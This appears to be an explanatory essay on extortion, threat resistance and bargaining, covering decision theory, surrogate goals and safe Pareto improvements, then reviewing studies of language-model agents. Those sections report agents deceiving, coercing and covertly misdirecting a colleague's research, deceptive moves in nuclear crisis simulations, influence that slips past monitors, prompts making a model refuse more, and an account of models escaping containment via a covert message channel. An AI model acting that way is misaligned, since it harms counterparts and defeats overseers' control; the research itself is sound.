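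These figures leave out the period before B has learned to pay, when A would have to punish almost every round. A can avoid most of this expense by starting with rewards. It might send B $20 every time B pays $10, then gradually reduce the reward and introduce punishments once B pays regularly. B responds only to the difference between what follows paying and what follows refusing, so the switch from an offer to a threat doesn't affect it.

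A reinforcement learner will also struggle to learn that giving in to a threat was a mistake. Giving in shows potential extortionists that the learner can be worth targeting, but the resulting harm comes much later than the benefit of avoiding the immediate punishment. If the delay is longer than the period over which the learner connects actions with results, it will never connect the harm with having given in.

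A model-based learner, which builds a model of what causes what and plans with it, has the same weakness. It would learn that refusing leads to harm, and would plan to pay. Its model would be correct but incomplete, leaving out that A punishes refusals only because it expects B to respond by paying. B would therefore treat the threat as a warning. Even an agent that would refuse an open threat on principle has to recognise this one as a threat before it can apply the principle. Agents also can't easily stop learning from patterns they don't fully understand, because much of the world is too complicated to learn about in any other way.

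Some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma come close to implicit extortion. Suppose that in each round both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat, and that if only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that keep one player's average gain at a fixed multiple of the other's. If A's strategy enforces a multiple of three, B can increase its own gain only by increasing A's three times as much. B does best by always cooperating, which gives it about 0.43 a round and A about 1.29. B is better off than if both always cheated but worse off than if both always cooperated, so whether A is extorting B or making B an unattractive offer again depends on the baseline.

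Learning programs can discover such strategies themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents trained to take into account how their opponents learn. Against naive learners, these agents learned to extort unfair cooperation, using policies similar to Press and Dyson's. They also sometimes cooperated after the learner had cooperated, because some reward helped to shape its behaviour.

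*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) argues that learners that judge actions by past success will generally stop short of full compliance, because they miss tiny advantages that matter only over a very long run. Extortion also works poorly against others who use it, because two players who each insist on three times the other's gain can both be satisfied only if they get nothing. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion can help cooperation to emerge but can't be the end result of evolution. It also finds that such strategies can become established in a population only if it is very small. Extortion is better suited to a lasting relationship between two unequal parties, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it.

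## Refusing threats and deflecting them

Suppose Alice has wired her button to a timer that will stop only if Bob pays $1,000. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he compares losing $1,000 with losing $10,000, and pays. He does so even if he knows that Alice picked him because she expected him to pay, and that she leaves people known to refuse alone, because nothing he does now can change the expectation she has already formed.

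An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. Before Bob knew whether Alice would threaten him, he could have compared the policies of paying and refusing. If his policy is to refuse, he loses more each time someone threatens him, but Alice will threaten him less often if she can predict that policy.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

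Suppose Alice predicts Bob's response correctly with probability a, whatever his policy is. She threatens him only if she predicts that he will pay, and she always presses the button if he refuses. If his policy is to pay, she threatens him with probability a, and he loses 1,000a on average. If his policy is to refuse, she threatens him only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, and he loses 10,000(1 − a). Refusing is better when

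10,000(1 − a) < 1,000a, or a > 10/11 ≈ 91%

| Alice's accuracy | Bob's average loss if he always pays | Bob's average loss if he always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 91% | $909 | $909 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 |
| 99% | $990 | $100 |

If the target would lose h if the threat is carried out and d by giving in, the cutoff is h / (h + d). Refusing therefore requires the most accurate predictor when the threatened harm is large and the demand is small. In the machine example, B would lose 5 from the penalty and 2 by giving in, so the cutoff is 71%. If Alice would press only half the time, the expected harm is $5,000 and the cutoff falls to 83%.

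A causal agent that foresaw this would also want to be a refuser, if it could bind itself before Alice made her prediction. For example, it could deposit $10,000 that it would forfeit if it ever paid, whereas an updateless agent would refuse without such a commitment.

Refusers also protect one another, because threats stop being profitable when too few targets pay. At 95% accuracy, Alice makes money on her threats as long as more than one in 39 potential targets is a payer. Below that, her mistakes cost her more than she collects, so she does better to stop making threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares resistance to extortion with a public good, which everyone would like others to provide. It also suggests that an updateless agent might give up making threats, because the agent could as easily have been the target. That argument works only if the agent's choice is strongly correlated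 with the choices of others.

### Threateners who ignore the policy

Some threateners may not care what Bob's policy is. Suppose a fraction k of them threaten everyone, and the rest predict Bob's policy perfectly and threaten him only if he would pay. Bob then loses $10,000 × k on average if his policy is to refuse and $1,000 if it is to pay, so refusing is better only if k is below 10%.

One reply is that ignoring Bob's policy costs Alice $500 every time he refuses. But she may ignore it on purpose. If she commits to pressing before she learns anything about Bob, his policy of refusing can no longer deter her, and she may hope that he will see this and pay. An updateless Bob can answer that he would refuse anyway, because she would have had no reason to commit without knowing his policy if doing so gained her nothing. This works only if Alice considers Bob's answer before she commits.

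### The dispute over functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a related theory that also recommends refusing blackmail. An agent following this theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer. Since a good predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, blackmail is less likely if the procedure's answer is "refuse". According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the online "rationality community" take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

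The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, and he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why it did not convince him. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became known, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse to pay rarely get blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

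By the formula above, if ruin is as bad as losing $10,000, refusing is the better policy only when the predictor is more than 99.99% accurate. At any lower accuracy, an updateless agent would pay the dollar too, so the two sides disagree only above that threshold. In that range, refusing saves most refusers $1 each, but the rare refuser whom the blackmailer misjudges loses the equivalent of $10,000.

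Supporters of the theory say its agents do better overall. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they face less blackmail, but they would do worse in a world where someone set out to punish them for their decision theory. He also points out that an engineer could get the same benefit by changing what a causal agent wants. If Bob's pride made giving in feel worse than losing another $9,000, he would refuse Alice by ordinary causal reasoning.

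Commenters on Schwarz's post gave two further replies. The first was that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a refuser can't be facing blackmail, and if the prediction is imperfect, the cases where refusing turns out badly are too rare to matter much. The second was that the person deciding might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, where refusing would prevent the real threat. Schwarz responded that he was sure he was not hypothetical. He accepted that selfish refusers often do better on average, but he preferred to test a theory by how it handles each decision problem, regardless of how the problem arose.

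Schwarz's more technical complaint is that the theory requires an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, that a fixed procedure gives an answer it doesn't give. There is no good account of what would follow if it did. This objection doesn't affect the 91% figure, which an engineer could use to choose Bob's policy in advance. It is still disputed whether that figure gives Bob a reason to refuse once the timer is running.

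### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible commitment, so each wants to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this, they crash.

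"First" here refers to what each agent knows, not to clock time. An agent that studies the other's commitments before making its own has in effect moved second. Becoming updateless doesn't get an agent out of the race, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. A real agent has limited time to think, so it must still decide how much to learn before becoming updateless.

Even commitments meant only for self-defence can conflict. In the post's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as a fair demand. As a numerical illustration, suppose A and B must divide ten units of something, and A has no use for more than five. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each side 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained, so A gets 3⅓ and B gets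 6⅔. If A treats any offer below 5 as bullying and B treats any offer below 6⅔ the same way, they need 11⅔ units in total but have only ten, so both are committed to fighting.

Agents could avoid incompatible demands by making their commitments conditional, but they may be unwilling to do so. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead demand 60% unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment. But each might keep its commitment unconditional for fear that the other would exploit this exception by demanding more.

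People rarely ruin each other this way, partly because they find it hard to make binding commitments and have reputations to protect. *The Commitment Races problem* warns that an AI system could bind itself by editing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) accepts that two commitments made in ignorance of each other can destroy both sides, but disputes that agents are under pressure to commit so quickly. If agents can safely wait until they can verify each other's commitments, much of the danger disappears.

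### Knowing what to refuse

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them. Suppose B refuses to act whenever the choice is to lend the machine or lose 5. If the 5 is damage from rust, refusing won't make rust any less common, just as it wouldn't deter a threatener that ignores B's policy. If threateners predict B perfectly, refusing is better than paying only if rust makes up less than 40% of the cases B would face if it paid. If B also mistakes offers for threats, it will lose trades it would have liked.

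B has no agreed definition for sorting these cases, because people disagree about the baseline that separates threats from offers. One candidate, from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, is what the threatener would have done if it were only maximising its own utility. But if A would gain slightly from smashing B's machine, the baseline is to smash it, so demanding money to leave it alone counts as a trade. This baseline can also make too much count as extortion. A law that punishes bystanders for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of anyone who is wholly selfish, though most people benefit from it.

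An updateless agent might do without a definition by asking how often it would face a given choice under each policy, then adopting the policy with the best average result. This gives sensible answers for rust and offers. But B would need to know how A's behaviour depends on B's policy, including policies B doesn't have, and A may be hiding that it is making a threat. B would then be relying on the kind of supposition that Schwarz says nobody knows how to evaluate.

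### A floor under the utility function

A different approach is to change what the target wants, so that a threat has less force or does less damage. Stuart Armstrong has proposed ignoring differences between extremely bad outcomes. The designers choose a level F so low that the world would almost certainly fall below it only if someone deliberately made it do so. They then replace the agent's utility function U with

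U′ = max(U, F)

For example, suppose an agent starts at 0, and a threatener demands something worth 50 to the agent. If the threatened outcome is −10,000, a credibility of 1% makes the agent comply, because the expected harm is 100. With a floor at −100, the expected harm is only 1, so the agent refuses. The threatener also has no reason to plan anything worse than −100, because a worse outcome wouldn't frighten the agent more.

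The floor doesn't stop smaller threats. A threat to bring about an outcome of −100 would still work if its credibility were above 50%. An agent near the floor may also gamble recklessly. At −90, it would be indifferent between staying put and taking a 10% chance of 0 with a 90% chance of −10,000, since U′ treats −10,000 as −100. Armstrong's alternative keeps the ranking of outcomes below the floor but scores them all slightly higher than the floor itself. A threatener would then aim for exactly F, and the agent would still prefer bad outcomes to worse ones. The agent would oddly prefer outcomes below the floor to the floor itself, but it should almost never end up there.

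### Surrogate goals

A floor limits how bad a useful threat can be, while a surrogate goal is meant to make the threatened outcome harmless. The agent adds a goal about something that otherwise matters little, so that threats target it instead of what the agent cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). His example is someone who fears death threats and comes to care as strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about avoiding death. Extortionists can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill.

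For Bob, a simpler surrogate is Alice's own money. Suppose he hands his negotiations to an AI agent that minds Alice burning $500 as much as it minds her pressing the button. Pressing also costs her $500, so she can make either threat on the same terms. If the agent pays 80% of the time, the averages are:

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | $700 | $700 |
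| Bob's average loss | $2,800 | $800 |

The surrogate goal removes the $10,000 loss Bob would otherwise suffer in one case out of five. It doesn't end extortion, because he still loses money whenever his agent pays.

According to Baumann, a surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's ordinary behaviour, which is why he chose something as rare as a sphere of a particular size. The goal could instead stay dormant until someone makes a threat, but the agent would then need a reliable way to detect threats. The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original goals. If it were preventing murder, for example, a death threat would target both goals. It also helps if the harm to the surrogate has no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants to make a worse threat can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

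Baumann also wants the change to leave threats about as attractive as before. If the surrogate makes threats more profitable, the agent will attract more of them. If it makes them less profitable, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it by targeting the original goal. This balance is hard to keep because costs change. For instance, a new mining technique might make platinum spheres cheap.

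Alice may still prefer to threaten to press the button. If both threats cost her the same to carry out, she is indifferent, so Bob might make burning money slightly cheaper for her than an equally persuasive threat to press the button. She may also doubt that his agent cares about burned money. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the surrogate goal is a sham, she expects a threat to burn money to succeed only 76% of the time. To match her usual $700, the threat would have to cost her no more than $250 to carry out. DiGiovanni describes this kind of discount as compensation for the threatener's risk.

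A death threat against Bob may also move his relatives to pay. If each relative adopted a different surrogate goal, Alice might find it easier to threaten Bob's life than to threaten all the surrogates separately.

The agent may also want to undo the change. Once it cares about spheres, threats to make spheres are bad for it, so it has a reason to drop that goal or protect it with another surrogate. Yudkowsky considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks the agent could be made to value keeping its new goals, and that an updateless agent would avoid the problem. Such an agent could keep its original goals and follow a policy of responding to threats against the surrogate as if they mattered.

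### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study people who have representatives play a game for them and can agree to change the representatives' goals and options. They prove that, under certain assumptions, finding such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

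*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second player can also concede, which would give the first player 8 and the second 0, but it never does because swerving is always better for it. Before playing, the two agree to play a substitute game in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and binding commitments turn the pair of answers into real actions and payments.

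| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, when the first player dares and the second swerves, the second really concedes and the first pays it 3, so their payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 8 and 0. When both dare, they use a lottery in which they really crash with a probability of only 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

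The substitute game replaces every payoff v in the original with 0.5v + 2.5. This doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve. If they play the substitute as they would have played the original, neither can end up worse off. This holds even if they disagree about who would have won the original game, a disagreement that often makes an ordinary settlement impossible. It does require them to treat games with the same structure alike, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states explicitly. People who respond differently to equivalent descriptions of a medical operation might not meet this requirement.

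Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how an outsider can help. In an ordinary game of Chicken with the same payoffs, the players can promise an outsider 24 if both dare, and commit to avoiding the real crash in that case. If each dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the promise is worth 24/36, or two-thirds, to the outsider. The players sell it for that price, share the money and still face their original payoffs. Such improvements exist in almost every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss, provided an outsider thinks the promise might pay out.

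They tested their other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made improvements much more common and much more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since there was more to divide.

Even when an improvement exists, an agent may refuse to take part. Once Bob has a surrogate goal, a failed negotiation no longer hurts him, so he has a reason to tell his agent to refuse more often. Alice would expect this and go back to threatening the button. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that an agent's demands should stay the same whether or not the other side takes part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that bargain as usual but switch to a less destructive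 outcome if they clash and both are willing. Each agent prefers to use such a program under certain assumptions, including that it can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and that it doesn't expect agents who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part.

### Surrogate goals in language-model agents

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. The researchers used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on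 pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario.

They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it;
- fine-tuning on examples in which the model responded to surrogate threats as it normally would to ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then responds to the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals; and
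- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The fresh context matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, and Alice would then have no reason to use the surrogate.

Fine-tuning matched the model's usual responses most closely, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation step, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

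The team also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had started caring about burning money in general. With the three-step procedure, the models' choices changed by at most about 1% to 5%. The change was about 9% with fine-tuning, and more than 10% with the simple prompt when the model answered without written reasoning. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on standard tests of ability, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of them, apparently because the model refused more questions.

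These results come from fairly old models in simple situations, and the researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before they could test anything. Some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The scenarios had no live threatener who could choose between the rumours and the fire. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

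## Experiments with language-model agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues had two language-model agents exchange messages in five settings. One agent, the influencer, received a goal and an instruction to pursue it by persuasion, deception or coercion. In baseline runs it had no such instruction. The agents were peers in two settings, and in the other three the target reviewed requests that its rules gave it grounds to reject.

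### Bargaining over a meeting

In one peer setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The influencer scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable time, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no deal. In baseline runs, where it was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. All three routes raised that share, but many negotiations then ended without a deal.

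| Route | Preferred time | Another time | No deal | Highest average score these shares allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.8% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The last column assumes that every other agreed time was acceptable, in which case the baseline average could not have been above 0.51 either. Persuasion therefore led to the preferred time 13 times as often without improving the average score, and Smith and colleagues put its overall effect close to zero. Deception raised the average by 0.29.

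Most of the breakdowns involved the target Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer turned down. The instruction to persuade lowered the influencer's score in five of the six pairings with this target, but raised it in seven of the 12 pairings with the other two targets. Across all 18 pairings, coercion raised the score in nine and lowered it in seven, while deception raised it in 15 and lowered it in none.

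Influencers instructed to coerce hardly ever settled for a middle option. They gave up a likely compromise for roughly even odds of getting everything or nothing, and when they got nothing, neither user got a meeting. However, the coercion runs stopped after eight turns instead of twelve, so some of the failed negotiations might have ended in a deal with more time.

### Steering a colleague's research

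In the other peer setting, two AI researchers both worked on how to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgments. They shared a forum, a leaderboard and a set of files. The influencer secretly aimed to move its colleague to an unproductive line of work. Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion here. A separate model read the colleague's whole session and the forum, then scored from 0 to 1 how far the colleague had moved in the influencer's direction. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction.

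The hidden aim increased changes of direction by 21 percentage points. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer a copy of itself, but influencers running GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no detectable effect. Changes of direction rose significantly in 12 of the 23 pairings and did not fall significantly in any. The agents had up to 16 turns, and influence was much weaker in shorter conversations.

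Calling this persuasion is questionable. If the influencer knew the work would not produce useful results and its colleague came to think it promising, the influencer deceived its colleague, even if each of its statements was true. The colleague also had little to check the advice against, since it often takes a long time to learn whether a line of research will succeed.

### How far the routes can be compared

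Across the three review settings, the instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19 and the instruction to coerce by 6. These figures don't isolate the effects of deception, persuasion and coercion.

Influencers told to use one of the routes had more chances to succeed than those in the baseline runs. A baseline run ended with the target's first decision, while an instructed influencer could continue after a refusal and send up to four messages. Suppose a target has a 5% chance of approving each time it decides, independently of its earlier answers. Four decisions would give an approval rate of about 19%, a rise of 14 points even if the messages had no influence. This is only an illustration, since real targets' answers are unlikely to be independent. The extra chances affect all three routes, so they cast more doubt on the size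 of the effects than on their order.

The instruction to persuade forbade invention, yet 57% of the persuasion runs contained a claim that the scenario's documents contradicted, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The runs with false claims produced 62% of the approvals. Smith and colleagues found a similar effect when they excluded these runs, so false claims probably don't account for all of it. Still, the 19-point effect comes from telling a model to persuade, and honest argument alone might have a larger or smaller effect.

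Some models refused to coerce other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs in which it was instructed to. The 6 points for coercion are therefore an average over many runs in which nobody made a threat, and they reflect the models' willingness to coerce as well as their ability.

Influencers that made threats rarely relied on them alone. Of 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either at the target's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Influencers also made false claims in 42% of the coercion runs.

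The experiments also did not control for whether models recognised that they were in a test. A model that recognised this might behave better than usual, or act with less restraint because nothing real was at stake.

### Why a target might comply after a threat

When targets refused a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. They never gave the threat as a reason for approving a request, although Smith and colleagues found 71 sentences in the approval messages that mentioned a threat or its costs.

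They offer two explanations for these approvals. The arguments may have convinced the target, with the threat contributing nothing. Or the arguments may have given the target a way to concede without seeming to back down, as people and governments sometimes do. Only the second would be coercion under Nozick's conditions, which require the target to act partly to avoid the harm.

Some of the results favour the first reading. One influencer that almost never made threats won approval about as often as another that made them in nearly every run, and more often than two that made them in every run. But these influencers ran on different models, which may differ in how well they argue. Presenting the same arguments with and without a threat would be a better test than asking the target for its reasons, since a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision.

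### Which threats models take seriously

Language models don't reliably weigh how credible and harmful a threat is against the downside of complying. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote prompts that spelled out which threats to ignore. In one example, someone threatens to kill an immortal being, which isn't credible. In another, a protester demands that a manufacturer stop making a product and threatens to stop watering the protester's own houseplants, which wouldn't harm the manufacturer. In a third, a rude customer threatens to destroy a meal unless the restaurant owner pays $10,000, far more than the meal is worth. The researchers also told the model in the prompt that giving in is sometimes rational. A model that refuses every threat may therefore be resisting pressure out of habit, without having worked out that refusal is the better policy.

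A model also has to tell threats from offers. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming 2026 paper on this by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*. It studies how models reason about threats and offers, but not how well they use them.

The way a prompt presents a model's relationship with others can affect whether the model makes threats. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) compares an ordinary prompt with versions framed around trust and distrust, using 200 runs of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced coercive answers in 41.5% of the ordinary runs. The trust framing reduced coercion, but the distrust framing did not significantly increase it. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Grok 4 rarely coerced under any framing, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would stop them from doing so.

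### Threats in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side publicly announced a move and privately chose one, which could differ from the announced one. Their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

The models made 268 nuclear-level moves that Payne could follow up, ranging from alerts to strikes. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them, and after 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use or higher. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Their mildest move was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

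These figures suggest that nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down, but measuring their effect would require comparing how opponents responded to threats with how they responded to milder moves. The setup may also have encouraged escalation, because the instructions gave one side a leader who liked taking risks.

Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible about half the time, but in games without a deadline they believed it would hold back. They escalated, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, sometimes by striking late against an opponent that had come to expect restraint. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

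Even when both sides found each other credible, they did not always keep the peace. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended after seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. But Payne ran each of these matchups only once.

The gap between announcements and actions also made deception possible. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents failed to adjust, although the record of past moves they received showed this pattern.

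### Does persuasion affect unrelated work?

Trying to change an agent's view on one question might also affect how it does other tasks. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their view on a controversial question, presented an argument for the opposite view, and had them restate that opposite view in their own words. The agents then did an unrelated task, either web research or a difficult programming problem. For comparison, other agents had either a neutral conversation with the same number of turns or no conversation before the task. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

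| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time taken | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Web research: sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: time spent on the code | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Agents that heard a persuasive argument spent 56% longer on web research and covered 16% more sites than agents that had a neutral conversation. They took about half as long on coding and made larger revisions, though not more of them. But on most of these measures, they behaved much like agents that had no conversation, so the neutral conversation seems to have changed behaviour at least as much as the persuasion did.

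Other results also make it doubtful that a change of belief caused the differences. Web activity rose whether or not the argument had changed the agent's stated view, and the combinations of personality and argument that changed more views did not reliably have larger effects on later work. Agents also often changed their stated views without any persuasive technique. GPT-4.1 nano switched sides and stayed there in 52% of trials without a technique, compared with 63% to 69% with one. A small Llama model switched in 87% of trials without a technique, more often than with any technique.

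Jeong and colleagues also tried assigning the agent a belief just before the task, without a conversation. Agents told that they believed a claim made 3.2 web searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they disbelieved it and 4.3 for a neutral group. After persuasion in conversation, agents had instead made more searches than after neutral talk (3.1 compared with 2.5). Earlier text can therefore affect how an agent does unrelated work, but these experiments give little reason to think that adopting a belief has a consistent effect on that work.

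### Persuasiveness and vigilance

An agent that nobody could persuade could not learn from others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, discuss the example of a judge, who should respond to good arguments without always siding with the most skilful advocate. A useful agent has to tell good advice from bad, an ability that psychologists call vigilance.

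*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured vigilance in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among real websites, pick the best offer from a set of listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, each model's average success rate was between 67% and 74%. Helpful advice raised success by 20 percentage points, to 91%, while misleading advice lowered it by 41 points.

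Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from bad advice about it. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, the correlation between success without advice and success under misleading advice was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Vigilance also varied within a single model. Misleading advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's performance by 75 points in web navigation but only 10 in choosing code.

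The models could often recognise bad advice when asked to assess it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the misleading adviser's recommendations at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was trusting the adviser too readily.

They tried two remedies. The simpler one warned the model that the advice might be manipulative. The other split the decision among separate queries, one to extract the recommended action, one to rate that action without seeing the adviser's wording, and one to choose an action without any advice. A formula then weighed the recommendation against the independent choice, adjusting the adviser's influence as the ratings came in.

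| Remedy | Change in success under misleading advice | Change in success under helpful advice | Share of misleading advisers above which the remedy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | +18 points | −16 points | 46% |
| Separate queries | +36 points | −17 points | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming every task matters equally. Separate queries gain 36.4 points when the adviser is misleading and lose 17.2 points when it is helpful, so they improve results overall only if more than 17.2 / (36.4 + 17.2), or 32%, of advisers are misleading. An agent that usually gets good advice would do better without either remedy, unless mistakes are much worse for it than missed opportunities.

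Because GPT-5 was always the adviser, this experiment doesn't show whether persuasive models are also vigilant. Suttle and Lillis review earlier studies in which larger models, and models that reason before answering, were both better at persuading and harder to persuade. The gains in persuasiveness from size may level off, however. Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of persuaders, since the same model could do well in one setting and poorly in another. Skill at persuading also didn't make a model immune to its own methods, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 redirected the research of a copy of itself.

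### How beliefs spread through groups

A single message can be enough to change what an agent in a group does. During security tests in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson and colleagues recount that the agents had found a way to use a package manager as a shared message board. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. The post seems to have changed what the first agent believed it had permission to do, though whether it was deception depends on what the sender believed.

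*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies larger groups under controlled conditions. The researchers arranged agents in five networks taken from Twitter, each with 18 to 42 members. One agent promoted a policy statement, and in half of the runs a second agent argued against it. The other agents read a feed and could post, comment, like or repost. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked these agents how far they agreed with the statement, and turned the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers into a score from 0 to 1. They tested four models on 55 statements and ran each combination of model, statement, network and condition twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

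With one persuader, opinions generally moved towards its position. With two, average opinions ended much closer to what the model would have answered without any discussion, but individual agents' opinions still shifted. In the runs with GPT-4o, the share of agents that ended opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two. With two persuaders, 58% of agents started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one.

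On all four models, when two persuaders competed, agents that saw more posts from one side tended to move towards that side in the next round. Each post was associated with a shift of less than 0.01, but an agent saw about 50 posts from each persuader over a run, and the combined shift came to roughly a fifth to a third of the scale.

Agents that were not instructed to persuade also spread the persuaders' influence. On all four models, when one of these agents relayed the opposing persuader's position, the agents that saw it tended to move against the statement. Relays of the supporting position had a reliable effect on only two models. The total shift from relays was usually around a tenth of the shift from direct posts, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single relayed post from the opposing side had about as much effect as a direct one. Someone who monitored only the original persuaders would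 miss this influence.

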